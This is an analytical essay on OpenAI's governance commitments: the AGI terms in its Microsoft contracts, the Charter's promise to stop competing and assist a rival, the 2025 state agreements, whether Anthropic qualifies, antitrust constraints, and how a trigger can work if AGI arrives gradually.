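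The terms on research were probably the most important for AGI itself. OpenAI's definition of research property included "models intended for internal deployment or research only". Laboratories normally have a new system for some time before selling it, so the first AGI would very likely begin as an internal model. On a plain reading of OpenAI's announcement, Microsoft had rights to such models until the panel verified AGI or 2030 ended, whichever came first. Nolan read the terms more narrowly, writing that Microsoft would not get the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or core architecture of research models. The announcement is badly worded on this point. It lists weights and architecture among the things Microsoft keeps, but only "beyond" the internal models it has just mentioned.

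The arrangement was still in force four months later, on 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. That day, OpenAI and Microsoft published a joint statement to reassure people that their own deal had not changed. They said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026).

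The companies did not say what the definition was. It is very unlikely to have been the 2023 formula in its original form, because the recapitalization had abolished the profit caps, so there was no longer a maximum profit to which early investors were entitled. The companies may have kept $100 billion as a fixed number, gone back to the 2019 wording or agreed on a new one in October.

### What the April 2026 amendment left in place

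On 27 April 2026, two months after that reassurance, the companies amended the agreement again. *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the changes. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is now non-exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total that the announcement does not give.

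AGI would therefore no longer trigger most of the changes it would have triggered under the October terms. Microsoft's exclusive licence and Azure's exclusive hold on the API have already ended, and the revenue-share payments now depend on calendar dates.

OpenAI took a risk when it agreed to the April terms. If the panel had verified AGI in 2027, the October terms would have ended the revenue share about three years sooner than the April terms do. But if the panel had never verified AGI, OpenAI could have kept owing Microsoft a fifth of its revenue indefinitely. The old trigger would have been worth a lot of money to OpenAI if it had been confident that a panel would soon confirm Altman's forecast of AGI by the end of 2026. Its decision to give up the trigger suggests some doubt, although it also gained the freedom to sell through Amazon and Google, which may have been worth more.

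The announcement doesn't mention the panel, Microsoft's research rights or the compute thresholds. Reporters mostly concluded that the whole clause was dead. Field (2026) wrote in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* that there was no longer a panel or any language about what would happen if someone declared AGI. Willison wrote more cautiously that the clause was dead "as far as I can tell", based on the phrase about technology progress. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* called the phrase an "apparent reference" to the clause.

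The phrase is weaker evidence than this coverage suggests, because in the announcement it applies only to the revenue share. OpenAI also called the new deal an "amended agreement", and an amendment normally keeps the other terms in force. The April licence covers "models and products", the same words OpenAI had used in October for the rights it distinguished from research rights. So Microsoft's research rights may well continue on the old terms, under which the panel would still decide whether they end before 2030.

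There are reasons to doubt this too. The companies said they wanted to simplify their partnership, and it would be odd to keep a panel of experts for a single right with less than five years to run. Field also states definitely that the panel is gone, although her article gives no source for this beyond the announced terms. Microsoft might have given up its research rights in April, or the companies might have set a fixed end date for them.

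The announcement and the press coverage leave the question open. The amended contract would settle it, and a detailed description of the contract in Microsoft's filings or in the prospectus for OpenAI's planned stock-market listing might too.

If the research trigger survived, it still has some commercial value, because OpenAI could use a verified declaration of AGI to cut Microsoft off from its methods and unreleased models. But this would mainly protect OpenAI's trade secrets from a partner that is now free to build AGI by itself or with OpenAI's competitors.

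### What the nonprofit lost

Excluding AGI from Microsoft's licence served a public purpose as well as a commercial one. It left the nonprofit's board free to decide what to do with AGI, including whether to sell it at all. Not For Private Gain considered this central, because OpenAI had created its commercial subsidiary in 2019 only to pay for building AGI that would benefit everyone. The group believed the restructuring made OpenAI's commercial goals an end in themselves.

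The campaigners compared eight features of OpenAI's structure before and after the restructuring. They gave only one, nonprofit governance of AGI, a plain "No" for the outcome. The attorneys general had won back part of the nonprofit's control, but not its right to govern AGI.

How much the nonprofit lost in practice depends on what it would have wanted to do. Not For Private Gain probably overstated the loss slightly when it wrote that the possibility of leaving AGI uncommercialised no longer exists. None of the announced terms obliges OpenAI to sell a model, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can still halt a release. Under the October terms, a verified declaration would also have ended Microsoft's rights to models that OpenAI kept for internal use, so OpenAI could still have kept AGI in the laboratory, at least after the panel had verified the declaration. While the panel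 deliberated, Microsoft would still have had its research rights, apparently including rights to the system under review.

The nonprofit's more practical loss is the ability to release AGI selectively. Suppose the Foundation decided that AGI should go first to hospitals and public laboratories, at cost, and that nobody should sell it for five years. Under the old contract, it could have done that without Microsoft's consent. Today the system would presumably count as one of OpenAI's models or products, so Microsoft would have a licence to it through 2032. The Foundation would have to persuade Microsoft to hold back, or withhold the system from the hospitals too.

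Microsoft's licence does end, so the Foundation could regain some of this freedom if AGI arrives in 2033 or later and the companies have not extended the licence. But Altman forecasts that AGI will arrive about six years before then.

### Whether the clause was worth keeping

The best argument for dropping the clause is that it made an enormous sum of money depend on a question nobody knew how to answer. The 2019 contract borrowed its definition from a statement of principles, which had never needed to be precise enough for a lawsuit. The 2023 definition was more precise but measured something else. For six years, the decision also belonged to a party that stood to gain or lose billions of dollars by it. Nolan wrote that people saw the clause as a possible way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that it reportedly raised tensions between the companies. Such a clause can do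 harm even if nobody uses it, because each company has to plan for the possibility that the other will.

It's harder to show that the clause deterred investment. Microsoft put in more than $13 billion while the clause was in force. It had been thinking about OpenAI's unusual structure since at least March 2018, when its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Nadella about OpenAI's plans for a commercial arm. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk case and concluded that Microsoft's leaders had foreseen a possible dispute over the nonprofit's mission.

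Some investors might have liked the clause, because AGI would have freed OpenAI from its obligations to Microsoft, to the benefit of OpenAI's other owners. But the clause made OpenAI's stock hard to value, since investors had to guess whether a fifth of its revenue would go to Microsoft for two more years or for twenty. OpenAI cited "greater predictability" as a benefit of the April amendment, and this was a real advantage for a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

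Microsoft valued certainty too. Zeus Kerravala, a technology analyst, told Nolan that in October Microsoft had traded its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, which it was already struggling to maintain, for "technological certainty and long-term IP access". Microsoft's shares rose 2% on the news. The rise is weak evidence about the clause because the deal also settled the size of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

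OpenAI had deliberately left its investors in a precarious position from the start. Willison quotes a 2023 column in which Matt Levine imagined OpenAI's caps on returns and its AGI terms working exactly as written. OpenAI builds a superintelligence, the board pays investors their capped return and says "bye", and the investors have no legal recourse because they agreed to those terms. Levine was joking, but OpenAI had said publicly that it wanted something quite close to this, so if the clause made investors nervous, it was partly because the clause might have worked as intended.

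The argument for keeping the clause is that Microsoft could have held OpenAI to it. Nobody outside OpenAI has both the money and a legal right to insist on the Charter's promise to help a rival, and only the attorneys general could have made the nonprofit use its power over AGI properly. Microsoft, by contrast, had billions of dollars at stake, engineers who could examine OpenAI's models and a contract it could take to court. Under the October terms, OpenAI would have argued that it had built AGI, and Microsoft would have had a strong incentive to find flaws in that argument. A finding that survived Microsoft's challenge would have been more credible than a company's announcement, and governments and competitors could have relied on it too.

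This is a good argument, but it supports less than it may seem to. Microsoft would have made sure that OpenAI didn't declare AGI too soon. It would never have complained about a late declaration, which the public had more reason to fear because it would have left AGI in Microsoft's hands. The exclusion existed to restrain Microsoft, so Microsoft was unlikely to protect it. Microsoft's power to enforce the exclusion also let it trade the exclusion away, which it did twice in six months for things it wanted more. The public, whom the exclusion was meant to protect, had no part in either negotiation.

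Perhaps the companies could have kept the panel but removed the financial consequences of its decisions. Experts would have assessed OpenAI's systems every year and published their findings without affecting anyone's licence. That would have been more useful to the public than either version of the clause, but neither company would have had a commercial reason to pay for it. The money at stake gave both companies a reason to argue over whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but also a reason to want the question removed. Field observed that OpenAI may now never have to announce that it has reached AGI.

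## The Charter's promise to stop competing and assist a rival

In 2018, OpenAI publicly promised to stop competing with and start assisting a rival it didn't name, and it kept the wording through the restructuring. Microsoft could bargain over its AGI terms because it had signed a contract, but this promise has no such counterparty. California and Delaware mentioned the Charter in their conditions for letting the restructuring go ahead. It is much less certain that any of this obliges OpenAI to step aside for a competitor. The question had become practical by late 2026 because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, arguably fits the Charter's description of the rival.

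### The terms of the clause

The promise is in the Charter's section on long-term safety. It applies if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" gets close to AGI "before we do", and OpenAI gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements". The Charter names no one to judge whether a project qualifies, so OpenAI would make each decision first, presumably through the board of the PBC or the Foundation.

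The term "value-aligned" doesn't specify whose values count. It could mean that a rival must share OpenAI's mission, or only that the rival's AI must reliably do what people want, which is roughly what AI researchers mean by alignment. The first reading makes it easier for OpenAI to refuse to assist a rival, since two companies can both want AGI to benefit everyone and still disagree about who should get to use it.

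"Safety-conscious" describes an attitude, and a company can worry sincerely about safety without knowing how to make AGI safe. It's also unclear whether the rival must be more careful than OpenAI or just careful enough. Helping a more reckless rival win would make everyone less safe, but helping an equally careful one might be worthwhile just to end the race. A "project" could be a company, a government programme or an international consortium, in any country.

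The hardest phrase to interpret is "before we do". It could mean the rival comes close to AGI before OpenAI comes close, which would let OpenAI keep competing whenever it is close itself. It could mean the rival comes close before OpenAI has built AGI, so even a rival slightly behind OpenAI would qualify. Or it could mean the rival is likely to build AGI first.

The two-year test is ambiguous because "success" might mean building AGI or building it first. Suppose OpenAI and one evenly matched rival each have an independent 80% chance of building AGI within two years. If success means building AGI, the rival easily passes the test. If success means building it first, the rival fails, because its chance is 48%, half of the 96% chance that at least one of them builds AGI in that time. With three such companies, each has a 33% chance of being first.

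At most one project can have a better-than-even chance of winning, and in a close race there may be none. If the clause covers only a likely winner, it may therefore not apply in a close race, which is the situation OpenAI said it feared. That is a good reason to read the clause as including a rival that is level with OpenAI or slightly behind, although most readers would probably picture one that is ahead.

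OpenAI also didn't specify how much it would have to do. "Stop competing" might mean that it stops training new frontier models, or that it also withdraws ChatGPT from sale. Assistance might mean sharing safety research, or handing over researchers, computing power and model weights. The rival would have to agree, and it might not want the help. OpenAI could try to avoid the commitment by pointing to the need for an agreement, but the Charter leaves only "specifics" to the agreements, which suggests that the commitment exists before anyone signs one.

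OpenAI later described the clause in softer terms in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, as being about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them". A joint safety programme might satisfy that description, even if OpenAI kept selling the same products to the same customers.

The Charter's other commitments about AGI are broader. OpenAI promises to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also promises to do the research needed to make AGI safe, encourage other developers to adopt that research, cooperate with research and policy institutions, and provide public goods such as published safety research.

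The Charter's "technical leadership" principle is in tension with stop-and-assist. In it, OpenAI says that it must be at the cutting edge of AI because advocacy alone would not be enough to influence AGI's effects on society. A board that wanted to keep competing could cite this principle. The two are compatible if leadership is the ordinary policy and stop-and-assist is the exception for the last stage of development, and I think the Charter's order and wording support that reading.

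### The Charter's force before 2025

Until the restructuring, the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit arm supported the Charter. This contract set the company's rules and bound its investors. It gave the company a duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles, and these "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted the passage in a follow-up letter to the two attorneys general in May 2025.

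Directors who gave up a profitable business to help a competitor would normally expect their investors to sue, but under this priority rule OpenAI's investors had accepted in advance that profit came second. The nonprofit also managed the company through its wholly owned subsidiary, OpenAI GP LLC, so the nonprofit's board could have ordered the company to stop competing, and the attorneys general could have asked the board why it hadn't.

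But the rule only ranked the Charter above profit. It didn't make the clause clearer, and a board that honestly concluded that no rival qualified would have complied with the rule. The full agreement was never public, so other terms may have limited the passage.

In the same letter, Not For Private Gain asked the states to have OpenAI include a primary duty to both the mission and the Charter in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, worded at least as strongly as in the old agreement. The states secured part of this. The certificate includes the mission and says directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, but it omits the stop-and-assist clause.

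### What OpenAI agreed with the two states

The Charter appears instead in the fourth paragraph of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) (the California MOU). Under that paragraph, the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) puts more weight on conduct, listing among the commitments Delaware secured "the PBC using the principles" in the Charter to carry out the mission.

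The difference between the California and Delaware texts may be smaller than it looks, because the Delaware text is a press announcement, not the formal statement. Not For Private Gain cited both the fourth paragraph of California's document and the third paragraph of Delaware's formal statement for the phrase about the principles the PBC "will use", so the two formal documents are probably very similar.

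On the narrowest reading, OpenAI only has to publish the Charter, which it could do by leaving a web page online. "Will publish" is the only instruction in California's paragraph, and the rest describes the document. The list of decisions that need the Foundation's approval supports this reading a little, because it includes the PBC's governance guidelines and mission statement but not the Charter. The Charter is also missing from the list of changes for which the Foundation must give California 21 days' notice.

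Still, the words "will use" are hard to explain if OpenAI's only duty is to publish the Charter. The MOU calls its numbered paragraphs "Representations", introduces them with "It is therefore agreed", and records that the attorney general relied on them. If OpenAI published the Charter but ignored its principles, it would have told the state something untrue about how the PBC operates. An attorney in the Delaware attorney general's office also called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", according to Not For Private Gain. That would be a strange way to describe a duty only to publish, although a remark to the press after the deal is weak evidence of what the documents mean.

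A second possibility is that OpenAI must act on the principles. The Delaware announcement and the words "will use" in California fit this best. OpenAI could reasonably reply that its principles are the broad ideas in the Charter's headings, such as long-term safety, and that stop-and-assist is only one way of pursuing them. This is difficult to argue because the Charter introduces everything under those headings with a commitment to "the following principles". A better reply is that using a set of principles means weighing them together, including the one about technical leadership. So even if the states can insist that OpenAI follow the Charter, they might not be able to insist on a particular result.

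The Charter could also serve as evidence of what the mission requires. This reading depends least on the wording of the MOU, because the mission has legal force of its own. If a safety-minded rival came close to AGI, a court or an attorney general could ask whether the Foundation's directors still served the mission by racing against that rival. OpenAI says in the Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if it helped someone else succeed, and that a late race could leave no time for safety. Directors who had discussed the clause and given reasons for deciding that competing was safer could defend themselves much more easily than directors who had never discussed it.

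The Charter probably requires more than publication, but it falls well short of imposing an automatic duty to stop competing. The most OpenAI is clearly obliged to do is seriously decide, based on its mission, whether the clause applies.

Another problem is that OpenAI can edit the Charter. The MOU refers to the Charter "as published" at a particular web address, without specifying a version, which would have prevented any dispute over whether this means the text there in October 2025 or whatever OpenAI puts there later. California has the better argument, which is that the 2025 text applies, since it could hardly have relied on a text that did not yet exist.

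### Who says the clause is binding

The written summary of 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode recorded in November 2025, makes the most confident claim. It lists the Charter, including the stop-and-assist commitment, among the things that survived and says it "remains binding". The guest was Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and takes part in Not For Private Gain.

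Whitmer's own words in the interview were milder. He agreed with the suggestion by the host, Rob Wiblin, that the attorneys general would hold OpenAI to the clause, but said he would have loved to see some of the Charter in the PBC's certificate. He had not expected even a reference to it in the states' requirements. If the Charter did not guide OpenAI, he said, it would guide the attorneys general in overseeing the company, which he called "the next best thing".

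The statement Whitmer wrote with his colleagues at Not For Private Gain is even more guarded. They counted the stop-and-assist promise as preserved and wrote that OpenAI had "re-committed" to it, but said that legally binding the PBC would require a provision in its certificate, and that none exists. They also asked OpenAI to publish any information it had on how it would carry out the clause.

Both positions are defensible because they concern different kinds of obligation. A provision in the certificate would bind the PBC's directors directly. The MOU is an agreement with a state, and an agreement can bind a company without any change to its certificate. Not For Private Gain's statement is too strong if it means that only the certificate could make the clause enforceable, but the podcast's summary omits how much of the obligation depends on an uncertain reading of one sentence.

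### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026, the day before OpenAI and Microsoft amended their contract, OpenAI published five new principles that reportedly omit the Charter's stop-and-assist clause. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor, and index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* called the change a "180-degree shift". In the new principles, OpenAI acknowledges that it is "a much larger force in the world" than it used to be.

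The new document also put less emphasis on AGI. *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* counted two mentions of AGI, down from twelve in the Charter. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* noted the prominence of economic benefits, including a promise of "universal prosperity".

The April document was a second statement of principles, which OpenAI added without withdrawing the Charter. A copy of the Charter page archived two months later, on 24 June 2026, still had the clause, with the same wording as a copy archived in January 2023. Several of these reports describe the April document, not quite accurately, as a new edition of the Charter from which OpenAI had deleted the clause.

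This is awkward for OpenAI because it told the states that the Charter describes the principles the PBC "will use". If the company now follows the April principles and keeps the Charter online mainly for the record, it may not be using the Charter. OpenAI could answer that the two documents work together and that leaving a commitment out of a new text doesn't repeal it. That would be a good answer, but it would also mean admitting that the stop-and-assist commitment still applies.

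Altman had given a reason for the change of emphasis earlier that month. Euronews reported that he wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that he proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that in August he repeated the worry that a handful of companies or people might control AI.

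A serious objection to stop-and-assist is that it could concentrate power, which the Charter also commits OpenAI to avoid. If OpenAI stopped competing and helped the leading rival, that rival would have less competition and more resources just as it was about to build AGI. OpenAI accepted that risk in 2018, presumably because it thought a race would be worse, and limited the risk by requiring the rival to be value-aligned.

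### Whether the clause applies to Anthropic

Anthropic has a good claim to be safety-conscious. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. They would have desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) also reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

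However, early in 2026 Anthropic replaced its firm commitments to pause training with more flexible "public goals", according to the essay *Anthropic has solved alignment*. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Oreskovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

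But OpenAI would have trouble using this evidence against Anthropic. Coxon made the same accusation against OpenAI, and Hubinger's estimate was about AI in general. OpenAI also promised to match Anthropic's access for evaluators, which would be odd if it considered Anthropic careless. If "safety-conscious" means at least as careful as OpenAI, Anthropic very probably qualifies.

The evidence on values is more mixed. When Anthropic refused a Pentagon contract that lacked explicit bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose to strike without human oversight, Altman publicly supported its position. Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI then made its own Pentagon deal within hours of the refusal. Earlier that year, Altman had called Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements about ChatGPT "clearly dishonest", according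 to PPC Land's *Sam Altman calls Anthropic's Super Bowl ads dishonest in live interview*. A quarrel over advertising is weak evidence of what either company would do with AGI. OpenAI would have a stronger case that Anthropic is not value-aligned if it argued that Anthropic would share AGI less widely.

Altman's forecasts make it difficult to deny that AGI is close. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quoted him as saying that "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. He later forecast an internal AGI system by the end of 2026, just over two years before that term ends. Anyone who believes the later forecast and thinks Anthropic is no more than a year or so behind should give Anthropic a better-than-even chance of building AGI by the end of 2028.

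A March 2026 essay argued that OpenAI had met its own condition for stopping, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*. The summary says Altman's timelines had shortened to about two years while OpenAI's main models trailed Anthropic's and Google's on public leaderboards. The point about timelines is strong. The leaderboards are less helpful because they rank released models on today's tasks and can change within weeks. They don't cover the unreleased models that would matter most to a forecast about AGI. Solving a hard mathematics problem also wouldn't show how close any company is to AI that can do most paid work.

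Whether the clause applies therefore depends mainly on the words "before we do".

| What "before we do" means | Result for Anthropic in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic comes close to AGI before OpenAI comes close | The clause doesn't apply, if Altman is right that OpenAI is close itself |
| Anthropic comes close before OpenAI has built AGI | The clause probably applies, unless OpenAI already has AGI |
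| Anthropic is likely to build AGI first | OpenAI can reasonably say no, since neither company has a clear public lead |

Anthropic's delay complicates the last row. Postponing a training run for safety strengthened its claim to be safety-conscious but reduced its chance of finishing first. If only the developer likely to finish first can benefit from the clause, a rival can lose OpenAI's help by delaying its work for safety.

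OpenAI's other good argument concerns the number of rivals. If Anthropic qualifies by coming close before OpenAI finishes, Google may qualify too, and the clause has no rule for choosing between them. OpenAI could assist both, but they would still be racing each other. Altman's 2025 remark about a world of many AGI companies was a weak reason for abolishing the profit caps, but it is a better reason to doubt that stop-and-assist would still work, because if one of four companies withdrew, the other three would still be racing.

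An outsider who took the Charter's purpose seriously could reasonably conclude that the clause applies to Anthropic. OpenAI could also reasonably conclude that it doesn't, if it relied on the closeness of the race or the number of competitors. OpenAI would find it much harder to argue that AGI is too far away or that Anthropic doesn't care about safety.

### What OpenAI's leaders have offered instead

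OpenAI's leaders have come closest to answering the question in comments on a joint slowdown. On 11 September 2026, Fortune's editor asked Altman why he didn't meet the heads of Anthropic, SpaceX and Google DeepMind to agree on a safety plan. "I think that will happen," he said. He told Fortune OpenAI shouldn't push capabilities much further without more progress on alignment and on understanding what its models are doing. That week he had also told employees that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work, possibly together with other companies, according to a Bloomberg report that Oreskovic cited.

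The next day Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei on the need to "pace the frontier". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

A joint slowdown is a different remedy for the danger that the clause describes. Every company gives up some speed but keeps competing, whereas under stop-and-assist OpenAI alone would give up its position. A slowdown can work with several rivals and doesn't require anyone to pick a winner, but each company must trust the others to keep to it. OpenAI could stop competing without checking on anyone.

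That trust has been scarce. *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026) blamed the deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race-like dynamic. The two companies nearly agreed to stress-test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The talks collapsed after reaching the contract stage, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Mutual testing would have required far less of each company than leaving the market. If they couldn't finish that contract, a case-by-case agreement under the Charter would be very difficult.

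On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman explained their position further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on superintelligence's capabilities relative to people's, but also said it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They wrote that, from a commercial perspective, competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a ...". The 2018 Charter treated competition mainly as a danger late in AGI development. It might be compatible with Altman and Brockman's view of competition at earlier stages, but by Altman's own forecasts the late stage has arrived.

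### Whether OpenAI could lawfully keep the promise

Antitrust law gives OpenAI another reason for caution. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main U.S. antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between two leading competitors that one of them will stop competing could easily count as one. Amodei has said that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies hold certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not intend to wait for a waiver.

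On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an injunction. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs argue that the companies made their agreement "in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance.

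If that theory succeeded, it would be an even bigger problem for stop-and-assist. The Charter has been on OpenAI's website for years, and a rival that accepted its terms would have agreed with OpenAI to end competition between them, which goes well beyond agreeing to slow down. Good intentions might not be a defence. There is no easy way around the problem in EU law either. Constantin notes that the EU abolished individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004, and that the only safe harbour it has since created for competitors' joint standards covers sustainability.

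The law, however, treats stopping competition differently from assisting a rival. Section 1 applies to agreements, so it does not cover a company's own decision to stop training frontier models. OpenAI could also publish its safety research for every developer to use. The legal risk comes from negotiating the withdrawal with the rival that would benefit, or from giving that rival exclusive help. OpenAI could therefore keep much of its promise without a waiver by stopping first and asking the government's permission before assisting any particular developer.

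## What happens to an AGI trigger if AGI arrives gradually

OpenAI wrote the stop-and-assist clause and its first contract with Microsoft as if people could tell when AGI was near or had arrived. Since late 2024, its leaders have more often described AGI as part of a long, steady process with no single starting day. If they are right, a promise that takes effect at AGI might never take effect.

### From an event to a process

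In March 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it "used to view the development of AGI as a discontinuous moment" but had come to see the first AGI as one stage in a long series of steadily more useful systems. It concluded that a laboratory expecting steady progress can release each system and learn from it how to make the next one safe. If the laboratory instead expects a sudden jump, it can only practice for it by treating today's systems as more dangerous than they look, as OpenAI did when it held back its GPT-2 model.

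Altman had already begun to play down the moment of AGI's arrival. At the DealBook Summit in December 2024, as Alex Heath reported for The Verge, he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". He expected a long continuation from AGI to superintelligence, and said many of the safety concerns would not arise at the moment AGI was reached. A month later he called AGI "a very sloppy term" in an interview with Bloomberg, according to the PYMNTS article *Sam Altman*. He preferred measuring progress on OpenAI's five-level scale to asking whether a system is AGI.

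He went further in the summer of 2025. At a conference held by the software company Snowflake, he said that what AGI is mostly "doesn't matter", according to AI Magazine (2025). He cared much less about whether people declared "AGI victory in 2026 or 2028" than about the "shockingly smooth exponential" of progress, the magazine reported. When CNBC asked him in August whether GPT-5 brought AGI any closer, he replied that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to Newsio (2025). Windows Central later reported his suggestion that AGI might already have "whooshed by".

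But OpenAI's leaders kept talking about AGI as something that arrives. In January 2025, the month of the "sloppy term" interview, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). That September, he told an interviewer he expected extraordinarily capable models by 2030 that could do things people can't (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

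In 2026 the talk of arrival grew more frequent:

- March: Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", according to an anonymous blog post, AivoraAI's *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026*. Microsoft's Nadella disagreed, and Altman then described his remark as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one".
- Spring: Brockman said during the trial of Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI, according to techyes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*.
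- July: Altman said on a podcast that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. On another podcast he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and added, "This is the moment", as Fortune (2026) reported.
- August: TIME published interviews with OpenAI's leaders by Heath (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*, on the 26th. Four days later the Japanese news site Ledge.ai (2026) reported Altman's forecast of an internal system he could call AGI by the end of the year.
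- September: Brockman told the investment firm a16z that humanity had entered the age of AGI, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026).

Anyone who says that AGI is 80% complete, or will exist by December, must have some test in mind, even if unstated. The forecasts therefore fit badly with the view that the term has no useful meaning, and better with the milder view in OpenAI's 2025 account that AGI is a real stage of progress but little changes on the day a system reaches it.

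OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that AI doesn't need to match every human ability to become very useful or very dangerous, and that "it just needs to surpass enough of them." He added that as AI surpasses people in more ways, it becomes harder to tell how capable it is. By 30 November, when Altman and Brockman called for limits on AI's capabilities, their focus had shifted from AGI to superintelligence, and they described a series of thresholds rather than a single endpoint.

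### The argument from gradual progress

Suppose AI can do 30% of paid work better than people in one year, 45% the next year and 60% the year after. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at "most" such work, so AGI arrives during the third year. But nobody measures these percentages directly, each new model adds only a little, and experts' estimates might differ by 20 points. A company that would lose money or power by declaring AGI can keep saying that the evidence isn't good enough, and a few years later it can say that AGI came and went and nothing happened.

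Something similar may have happened in March 2026. When Altman told Forbes that AGI was basically here, OpenAI's October 2025 contract with Microsoft was still in force. It required OpenAI to pay Microsoft a fifth of its revenue until an expert panel verified AGI. OpenAI announced no declaration of AGI, and Altman's comment had no effect on the contract. Perhaps he didn't mean the remark literally, as he later explained, or perhaps OpenAI doubted that the panel would agree.

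The argument relies on progress being gradual in a particular sense, and OpenAI's account is vague about which. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected to this vagueness in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. It noted that forecasters usually call progress continuous when it follows the trend in past data. Such progress can still be very fast. If the share of work that AI does better than people doubled every four months, it would rise from 10% to 80% in a year. There would be no sudden jump, but people could honestly disagree for only a few months about whether AI could do "most" work.

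Progress also looks less smooth to people who deal with finished models. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied to OpenAI that there can be important "phase changes" between one model and the next, after which the old precautions stop working. He warned that anyone who waits to see the effects of exponential growth before responding will respond too late. His argument is a good objection to relying on lessons from the last model. It also strengthens the case for triggers, because a large step between two releases gives a decision-maker something definite to judge.

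Gradualism therefore seems broadly right about the underlying trend, but it is a less accurate description of what people see, which is a series of models with sometimes surprising new abilities. In either case, it is still possible to say that AI has passed a given level. Gradual progress makes the exact date uncertain, which matters more for some promises than for others.

### How a trigger can work without a sharp line

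Governments set speed limits even though driving becomes more dangerous gradually, with every extra mile per hour. The European Union's AI Act similarly presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The danger doesn't start at exactly that number, but the rule works because developers can estimate how many calculations they used, and because the European Commission can change the limit or designate a model that falls below it.

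OpenAI's definition of AGI sets no numerical threshold, and the Charter gives nobody the power to choose one. This drafting fault would exist even if AGI arrived overnight. Courts apply standards without numbers, such as "reasonable care", by deciding whether a particular case is clearly on one side. A vague trigger can therefore still take effect, though late. For example, if experts disagreed from 2027 to 2029 about whether AI outperformed people at most paid work, they would probably stop disagreeing once it outperformed people at 90% of that work.

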